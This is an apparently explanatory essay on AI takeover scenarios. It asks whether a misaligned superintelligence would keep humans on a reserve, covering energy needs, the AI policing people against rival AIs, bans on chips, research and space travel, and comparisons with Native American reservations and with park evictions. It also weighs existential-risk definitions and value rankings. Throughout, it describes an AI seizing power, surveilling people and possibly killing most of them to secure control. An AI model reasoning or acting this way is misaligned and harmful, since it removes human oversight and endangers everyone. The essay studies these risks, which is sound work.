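Uploads, people whose minds run as software, would need the least space and depend on the AI the most. If each used 20 watts, as a brain does, 8 billion of them would need 1.6 × 10¹¹ W, which a square of solar panels in space, 23 kilometres on each side, could supply. They would need no air or crops and could live in any surroundings the software could produce. But whoever ran the computers could pause, copy or edit them without their consent.

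### What people need beyond 800 gigawatts

As Yudkowsky writes in an essay published by MIRI, 800 gigawatts would keep 8 billion human bodies running, but growing their food would take much more power. The farm in Biosphere 2 received about 100 kilowatts of usable light, or roughly 50 watts per square metre, and produced food energy at an average rate of about 700 watts. Its crops therefore turned 0.7% of the light into food energy, somewhat less than the 1% assumed earlier for farms under lamps. At that efficiency, growing everyone's food under lamps would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ W instead of 1.6 × 10¹⁴ W.

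The building used far more power than its crew's bodies did. According to *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems*, the building's generators supplied an average of 700 kilowatts, or 88 kilowatts per person.

| What the power covers | Per person (W) | For 8 billion people (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 100 | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| Today's energy use | 2,400 | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| Growing all food under lamps | 29,000 | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |
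| Running habitats like Biosphere 2 | 88,000 | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Sunlight on today's cropland | 370,000 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Sunlight on today's cropland and pasture | 1,100,000 | 9 × 10¹⁵ |

People who farmed as they do now would therefore need over 10,000 times Yudkowsky's figure, nearly all of it as ordinary daylight. That is still about 2 parts in 100 billion of the Sun's output, so meeting these needs would hardly change what the AI gives up. The resulting heat matters more, because a billion copies of Biosphere 2 would give off more than half of what the earlier example allowed for all industry on Earth. Much of Biosphere 2's power went to cooling a greenhouse in a desert and making waves in its ocean, so a simpler design would need much less power.

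### The risk of a rival AI

People on a reserve might also be dangerous to the AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a serious problem for the first even if the people themselves stood no chance against it. The AI could try to secure everything it built against such a rival, or watch people closely enough to catch every attempt to build one. Soares thinks killing them would be easier, because clever people would keep trying to get around the monitoring.

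Carl Shulman replied in the discussion that the AI would have the resources for several superintelligent police officers per person, who could also help run the habitat and its machinery. They would be copies of AIs and robots it was already using everywhere else. If each officer ran on 20 watts, as a human brain does, five of them would use as much power as the body of the person they watched. Even at 10 kilowatts per officer, five for each of 8 billion people would use 4 × 10¹⁴ W, about a trillionth of the Sun's output.

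Soares's argument holds for an AI indifferent to people, since it would have no reason to keep guards when it could remove the danger altogether. For an AI with slight concern for people, Shulman's reply largely answers the argument, because keeping guards adds so little to what the AI already gives up by sparing people.

The reply is weaker for the first months after a takeover, when the AI would have few robots and people would still run chip factories and have weapons. Greenblatt says in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that an AI without complete control might improve its chance of keeping power by killing most people. If Soares is right that a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage, people would be hard to police for only a short time.

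The danger from a rival would also shrink as the AI grew. A rival that captured all the sunlight reaching the Earth would have less than a billionth of the energy of an AI with a complete Dyson swarm, and would be 31 doublings behind. The AI could therefore relax some restrictions after a few decades at little risk.

### What policing would rule out

Computer chips would be the obvious thing for the AI to control. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Shulman pointed out that hard disks are cheap, so people could easily hide a stored copy of an AI, but running it takes specialized chips with a lot of fast memory. An AI that took up 80 terabytes in storage would need about a thousand chips with 80 gigabytes each. Shulman was discussing how people might contain an AI, and he noted that few factories make such chips and that large groups of them are easy to find. The AI could take advantage of the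 same facts by taking over the factories and collecting the chips.

The AI would probably have to go further. Shulman also noted that developers can fit many of a large model's abilities into a much smaller one, so a limit that was safe one year might be too loose a few years later. Seven billion smartphones, each doing 10¹³ operations a second, could together do 10²⁶ operations in under half an hour, which is roughly what it took to train a leading model in 2025. Slow connections between the phones would make training a model this way impractical, but to be certain, the AI would have to ban such devices or put its own monitor in each one.

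Research would need similar limits. The AI would forbid work on machine intelligence, and it might also ban self-copying machines, brain enhancement and any encryption it could not break. It would have to watch for people working with pen and paper too, because someone could discover a better way to train an AI that way.

People would probably have no independent access to space. If someone launched a one-tonne factory that copied itself and doubled its total mass every year, it would reach a billion tonnes in 30 years, possibly somewhere the AI was not watching. The AI's simplest precaution would be to launch every spacecraft itself or put guards on board.

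An AI could keep people from becoming a threat by taking away dangerous tools or by supervising their use. Without advanced chips and laboratories, people would need less watching but would be poorer and sicker. If every machine had guards built in, people could have nearly any technology but almost no privacy. Shulman's guards make the resources needed for supervision manageable, but they don't make the AI prefer supervision to taking the tools away.

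### Confined with little technology, or rich without power

Shulman and Soares also differ over what life would be like if people survived. In the discussion, Soares gives a low probability to an outcome in which humanity is "confined to the solar system, and shackled forever to a low tech level". Apart from exotic possibilities such as aliens bringing people back, he sees no plausible future in which humanity avoids what he would squarely call death.

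Shulman imagines that humanity "gets a small resource share", and he thinks an AI could avoid confining people or restricting them to low technology while giving up little. A small part of the Earth's sunlight could supply his figure of a million watts per person, about 400 times what people use now.

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov argues that if a superintelligence keeps people at all, it has little reason to give them poor living conditions, because it could easily turn a small amount of matter into a very good place to live. Still, nobody could grow into a mind as powerful as the AIs in charge, since that would take far more matter than humanity had. Humanity's small share would also run out sooner than a larger one after the stars had burned out.

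The level of technology on a reserve would depend more on the AI's motives than on its resources. For example, sharing a cure it had already worked out would take almost no energy, so an AI that left people the whole Earth but let them die of cancer would be acting from caution or from a wish to keep them as they were. An AI that valued humans as a collector values old clocks might withhold cures in this way. To provide Shulman's version, the AI would have to care what people want for themselves.

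A strict limit on technology would also cause deaths in a crowded reserve. For example, a ban on everything invented after 1900 would remove most nitrogen fertilizer, antibiotics and many vaccines, and farms could no longer feed 8 billion people. Combining low technology with a large population therefore makes sense only if the AI accepts many deaths or supplies the food itself.

People's treatment of endangered species supports some of Soares's pessimism. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested that people are fairly kind to such species, but Shulman replied that people do not protect the animals for their own benefit. Wild animals would often like food and mates, and conservationists seldom provide either. Shulman said that even a legal guardian who sometimes cheated would be better for people than this kind of treatment. He contrasted both with an aligned AI that was really trying to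 help. A misaligned AI with slight concern for humanity could resemble the conservationist if it cared about the survival of the species, or the guardian if it cared about the interests of its members.

Nesov gives a reason to expect that people on a reserve would be treated better than animals are. Farm animals suffer because farmers get something useful out of them, and conquered peoples often suffered because their rulers wanted their labour. A mature superintelligence would have no use for people's work, so it would have no reason to mistreat them to get it. This is a good argument that people on a reserve would not be enslaved. It is a weaker argument that they would not be neglected, or changed by an AI that wanted to improve people according to its own taste.

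### What people could decide, and what they could not

People could still run much of their own lives. They could choose governments, make laws about property and marriage, teach their children, practise religions, write books and decide how many hours to work. None of this would threaten the AI, and an AI that cared even slightly about people would gain little by interfering. Even in a democracy, though, voters could not change the limits on chips or the borders of the reserve.

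They would depend on the AI for everything that happened on a larger scale:

| Reserve | People could manage | The AI would control |
|---|---|---|
| Solar system | Farms, cities and, with permission, other planets | Borders, dangerous research, travel to other stars |
| Whole Earth | Land, food and most ecosystems | Daylight, incoming heat, asteroids and space travel |
| Part of the Earth | Local land and water | All of that, plus the climate, oceans and air |
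| Sealed habitat | Daily life inside | Power, cooling, spare parts and possibly food |
| Uploads | Their shared surroundings | The computers their minds ran on |

If the AI stopped maintaining the gap in its swarm, people could not restore it. They might not know what had gone wrong, because the AI would control most of the instruments in space. In the podcast, Shulman argued that people can keep real authority over things they don't fully understand, as a president does over science policy, if honest advisers explain the choices. A misaligned AI might explain the choices accurately, but people on a reserve could not check independently.

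Formal ownership would offer little protection. A guest on Wiblin's podcast imagined a "small rump of legacy humans" who still owned a huge machine economy on paper but produced nothing and decided nothing. He compared them to monarchs, who once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. He was not certain that people would lose everything, since keeping them alive would take very few resources. But constitutional monarchs keep their palaces because parliaments and voters let them, and people on a reserve would depend on the AI in the same way.

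### Reservations in North America

Native American reservations are among the closest historical cases, because a stronger society set land aside for people it had overpowered. The United States often broke its promises when the land turned out to be valuable. An 1868 treaty reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux, an expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of about $106 million. The Sioux nations have refused the money because they want the land.

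Native nations lost far more land to changes in policy than to gold. In 1887 Congress began dividing reservations into private plots and selling what it called the surplus. By 1934, Native land had shrunk from 138 million acres to 48 million. Justin Farrell and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2021 that Indigenous nations have lost almost 99% of the land they once held in what is now the mainland United States, and that about 42% of the nations in their records have no recognized land today. The remaining land tends to be hotter and drier and is less likely to hold oil or gas.

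After an uprising in 1885, Canadian agents also required people on prairie reserves to carry a pass whenever they left, although no law authorized this. The system lasted for decades in some places.

Losing an independent food supply did lasting damage. Donna Feir, Rob Gillezeau and Maggie Jones studied the nations that had lived on bison before hunters nearly wiped the animals out in the late nineteenth century. Their people had been among the tallest in the world, but the generations born after the slaughter lost that entire height advantage. By the early twentieth century, child mortality was 16 percentage points higher in these nations than in those that had never relied on bison. Their incomes are still about 25% lower.

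Native Americans still have worse health than the US population as a whole. In 2022, their life expectancy was about 68 years, compared with 77.5 nationally. Most of them live outside reservations, so reservation life explains only part of the difference.

Self-government also mattered. Christian Dippel found in 2014 that reservations on which the government had forced separate bands to live together are about 30% poorer today than others. An AI that moved everyone into one region would be forcing whole nations to live together. Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves found in 1994 that tribal forests earned more when tribes managed them with their own staff instead of relying on federal officials. Both findings suggest the AI could make a reserve better for people just by letting them organize it themselves.

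### People moved for parks

Nature parks are a useful comparison because their founders usually meant well and wanted to protect something other than the residents. In 1961, Botswana's British administration created the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, partly so that the San people could keep hunting there. The government of independent Botswana moved most of them out in 1997 and 2002 and shut off the borehole that supplied their water. The High Court ruled in 2006 that the removals were unlawful, and in 2011 an appeal court allowed the San to reopen the borehole at their own expense.

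In 1991, Uganda turned the forests of the Batwa into national parks, mainly to protect mountain gorillas, and evicted the Batwa with little or no compensation. Many became landless labourers. A 2006 review of Indigenous health in Africa, by Nyang'ori Ohenjo and colleagues in *The Lancet*, cites a small survey in which more than half of the children in landless Batwa families died before age five, compared with about a fifth in families that had received land. Richer families may have found it easier to get land, so land may account for only some of this gap.

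An AI that valued the biosphere more than people might act like these park authorities, keeping the forests and moving the farmers out.

### Where the comparisons fail

Some of the differences from Native reservations favour people on a reserve. Millions of settlers wanted farms on Native land, while an AI could get nearly all its resources in space, so one that cared slightly about people would have less reason to keep taking more from them. Reservations were also poor partly because officials were corrupt, ignorant or short of money. An AI that wanted people to be healthy would have none of these problems, and its medicine could be far better than any hospital's today.

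The most important difference, and one that is much worse for people, is that those on an AI's reserve could appeal only to the AI, or to other AIs if there were several and they disagreed. The Sioux could sue the United States in its own courts, and the San and the Batwa could appeal to judges, journalists and foreign governments. Native Americans could also leave the reservation, and after 1924 all those born in the country were citizens, although some states kept them from voting for decades afterwards. They used these rights to regain some powers, such as running many federal programmes themselves under a 1975 law.

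## How much would be lost if humanity kept only a reserve

People on a well-run reserve might live long and comfortable lives, but many writers on AI risk would still call the outcome a catastrophe, because they count the loss of what humanity could have become as well as the number of people who die.

Such a catastrophe is usually called existential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." The second part of the definition covers disasters that everyone survives. Bostrom treats harm to one person similarly, counting life imprisonment as a terminal outcome, along with death.

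Confinement to a reserve would count as an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. Bostrom says that a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could recover. Humanity could also recover from a long confinement if the galaxies were still unoccupied afterwards. Ord calculates that waiting a million years to set out would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of range, and waiting a billion years about 20%. But an AI that had settled those galaxies in the meantime might not give them up.

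The loss would also have to be drastic. According to *A Map of the Universe*, radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Using that figure for single stars and Ord's 20 billion for galaxies, humanity's share would be roughly:

| What humanity keeps | Share of what it could have reached |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that falls on Earth | 2 × 10⁻³¹ |
| The Sun | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| The Milky Way | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
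| The Local Group (55 galaxies) | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

These shares are tiny, but one star is a great deal for the people now alive. The Sun's hydrogen would release about 8 × 10⁴⁴ joules if all of it fused. If people could store the hydrogen and burn it slowly, 8 billion of them could use a million watts each for

8 × 10⁴⁴ J ÷ (8 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ W) = 10²⁹ seconds, or about 3 × 10²¹ years.

Most of the loss would therefore fall on people who never came to exist and on anyone who wanted to become a much larger kind of mind.

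Bostrom's categories also leave room for disagreement. In a "crunch", human life continues but people can never become posthumans, beings with far greater abilities. In a "shriek", some kind of posthuman world arises but achieves only a sliver of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom lists a flawed superintelligence as one cause of a shriek. A reserve that held people to today's technology would be close to a crunch. If the AI let them improve themselves but wasted the rest of the universe, the outcome would be closer to a shriek. But an AI built on Earth is intelligent life from Earth, so someone who thought its activities were wonderful might deny that anything had gone wrong. Bostrom accepts that nobody can identify a shriek without deciding what is desirable.

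### Soares and Shulman on what matters

In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says he has not thought much about what kind of small future humanity might keep, if any. He thinks the answer matters little compared with "securing the cosmic endowment in the name of Fun". Another participant objects that Soares began by arguing that AI would kill everyone and is now arguing that survival would be bad too.

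Shulman replied that most people care much more about whether they, their loved ones and their society will be killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment. He noted that Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that everyone would almost certainly die, which Shulman thinks is false. He argued that anyone who said so while believing it false would be using deceptive rhetoric, which could frighten people who care less about distant galaxies into worrying more about AI. He compared this to climate activists claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill all of humanity.

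Soares denied misleading anyone, because he does expect people to die. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that it would be confined to the solar system. He also doubted Shulman's claim about what people want. Many say they care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their families, but he guessed that they would realize on reflection that they were mistaken.

Neither Shulman nor Soares gives evidence about what people would conclude on reflection. But even if Soares is right about values, Shulman is right about warnings, because listeners need to know which outcome a speaker expects before they can judge how bad it is. Suppose someone puts the chance of a misaligned takeover at 40% and accepts Greenblatt's estimate that a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction. That person's chance of "doom" is 10% if the word means only extinction and 40% if it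 also includes permanent loss of control. *Varieties of Doom*, a later essay, argues that people who discuss AI risk shift between seven such outcomes and so appear to agree more than they do.

Greenblatt and Christiano expect more people to survive than Soares does, but they don't regard survival as success. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt writes that a takeover without extinction would still leave humans without power and would probably make the future much less good. He thinks that on typical worldviews, people should respond to the risk in much the same way whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% or 90% of humanity. Christiano, in the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, calls takeover an irreversible decision that is likely to be a mistake even if it doesn't kill billions. He wants humanity to build an excellent civilization as well as survive.

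### A division that people would choose

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose that people deliberately divide the universe in almost the same way. They would keep the Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and turn everything else within reach into whatever has the most moral value. The paper leaves open where the border should run, what counts as most valuable, and what people should do on their side.

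In one thought experiment, a genie grants one wish. It can do anything physics allows, but it cannot work out what is right. If people asked it for as much welfare as possible, it might replace them with beings that are better at being happy. Some people would accept this because they want the best possible world, whatever species lives in it. Others would think it monstrous to ask everyone to die for something better.

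The Binary is meant to satisfy both groups, and Baum and Owe mainly argue that neither would have to give up much. People could keep the whole solar system, or even the Milky Way, and still leave nearly everything else for improvement. Bostrom made a similar proposal in 2014. An AI would fill almost all of the reachable universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, but leave the Milky Way to people. By the figures above, the galaxy is one part in 20 billion of the reachable universe.

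Baum and Owe also think the compromise could prevent a war. People might fight over what to do with such powerful technology, and the world could still have thousands of nuclear weapons when they do.

The other main argument for the Binary is that it hedges against mistakes. People might ask an AI to maximize happiness and get a universe full of smiley faces, which would be worthless. With the Binary, they would at least still have the Earth, provided that the same mistake did not also destroy the border. The Binary would have failed in that case, but the result, an inhabited Earth surrounded by smiley faces, may be physically the same as the best outcome for a reserve under a misaligned AI.

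Baum and Owe consider the objection that people should improve the Earth too if something better could exist there. They have some sympathy with it, because they think it wrong to favour a species just for being that species, and they admit that they cannot definitively reject it. They also consider the opposite objection, that people should leave the whole universe in its natural state. They doubt this because the Earth seems far more valuable than any lifeless planet, so making other places more like it would be good. Their compromise offers little to people who value untouched nature everywhere, since keeping only the solar system would preserve fewer than one in a billion trillion stars.

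Another objection is that humans and the superior beings might do better living together, since the beings could help people solve their problems or enjoy keeping them as pets. Baum and Owe reply that this would not really preserve the Earth, and that beings who liked humans as pets might like the Earth even more as a wildlife preserve.

They leave a mathematical objection unresolved. If a plan has any chance of producing infinite value, adding or removing a planet doesn't change its expected value, because infinity plus or minus any finite number is still infinity. The Binary would then be no better or worse than any other plan with such a chance.

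### How the Binary differs from an AI's reserve

In the Binary, people choose the division. Baum and Owe value this partly because a compromise that everyone involved accepts is not forced on any of them. They admit that the process could never be completely fair, since future people and other species could not take part. But the people who built the AI would at least have to persuade one another, whereas a misaligned AI could set the border anywhere.

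People on an AI's reserve could not change the arrangement unless the AI agreed. The Binary could have the same problem, because the genie grants only one wish and people who changed their minds might be unable to call back machines that had spread to other galaxies. Baum and Owe discuss putting off the decision until humanity has thought about it more carefully, but do not try to settle whether humanity should wait. People could wait without losing much, since so few galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime.

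The largest difference is in what happens beyond the border. If the Binary worked, the rest of the universe would contain whatever people had decided was best. A misaligned AI might fill it with unconscious machinery, which most people would consider worthless. It might instead create minds that enjoyed their lives, which would make the loss much smaller, or minds that suffered. Greenblatt thinks an AI whose training left it with odd goals about humans could make the universe somewhat worse than an empty one.

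### How a reserve ranks under different views of value

How bad a reserve seems depends on what a person values. The table compares a reserve the size of the solar system with other outcomes, including a thousand-year pause in building superintelligence. In the total-welfare column, 1 is the best possible use of everything humanity could reach, and v is the value of what a misaligned AI would do with the same resources.

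| Outcome | Lives of people now alive | Total welfare | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep control and use the universe well | Best | 1 | Best |
| The Binary, if it works | Best | Almost 1 | Good, if people still control the AI |
| A thousand-year pause, then success | Ordinary lifespans | 0.9999998 | As good as today or better |
| A reserve that everyone lives to see | Possibly close to the best | v + 5 × 10⁻²² | Local only |
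| Extinction | Worst | v | None |

Someone who cares only about people now alive could find a reserve almost as good as keeping control, if the AI treated everyone well. Such a person might even prefer a reserve to a pause. Suppose people have 40 more years to live on average, and half of them die in the takeover, as Greenblatt expects. The survivors would then need to live 80 more years on average, instead of 40, to make up for the lost years of life. That is possible if the AI shares its medicine, but the AI might not share it. Many people who care about those now alive would also refuse to let half of them die so that the rest could live longer.

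Bostrom similarly notes that if a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world would come too late if it took eighty years, unless medicine or cryonics saved those people. He does not say whether to accept that standard.

For someone who values total welfare, a reserve is hardly better than extinction. If humanity keeps a share r of the resources, the total is

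r + v(1 − r),

compared with v if everyone dies. The difference is r(1 − v), which is at most about 5 × 10⁻²² for the solar system unless v is negative. Raising the chance that people use the universe well by one in a trillion would therefore be worth about two billion times as much as guaranteeing a reserve instead of extinction. This is why Soares can treat humanity's own small share as a detail. It also means that he should care a great deal about v, because even a slightly good or bad use of the galaxies would outweigh everything that happened on the reserve.

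By the same measure, a pause looks much better than a reserve. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov suggests that humanity could wait perhaps a thousand years before building superintelligence and still get much more than a sliver of the universe. At Ord's rate, the wait would lose only about one five-millionth of the reachable galaxies. Some people object that another disaster might strike during the wait, but Nesov answers that people would cause most of the dangers on that timescale, and that a civilization able to enforce such a pause could probably control those too.

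Judging by self-government gives yet another ranking, because an AI could treat people perfectly and still be their master. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if anyone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, even if that power is never used. A horse whose rider lets it wander is not free, because the rider can pull the reins at any time. The people of a reserve would not be free either, however rarely the AI intervened. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, so people who ran their own towns and schools would be better off than people who decided nothing.

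This standard also counts against a superintelligence that means well. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, defends rule by such a superintelligence, pointing out that the same argument would give people a reason to hope that God does not exist. Luck imagines a humanity that luxury has corrupted and that decides to attack every alien civilization that might become a rival. An AI able to act against human interests would stop the attack, but an AI that could never do so would let it go ahead. Luck prefers the AI that can intervene and concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone stopping them for the right reasons.

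The example is persuasive, but it does little to justify rule by an AI that seized power against its makers' wishes. Luck's defence applies only to a ruler that interferes when doing so is right, and Luck is not confident that even a friendly AI would meet that condition. A misaligned AI that banned research to protect its own position would be interfering for its own benefit. Someone who values self-government could still prefer living in that AI's reserve to extinction, since people there would govern some of their own affairs, but would rank it far below a world where humans could remove their rulers.
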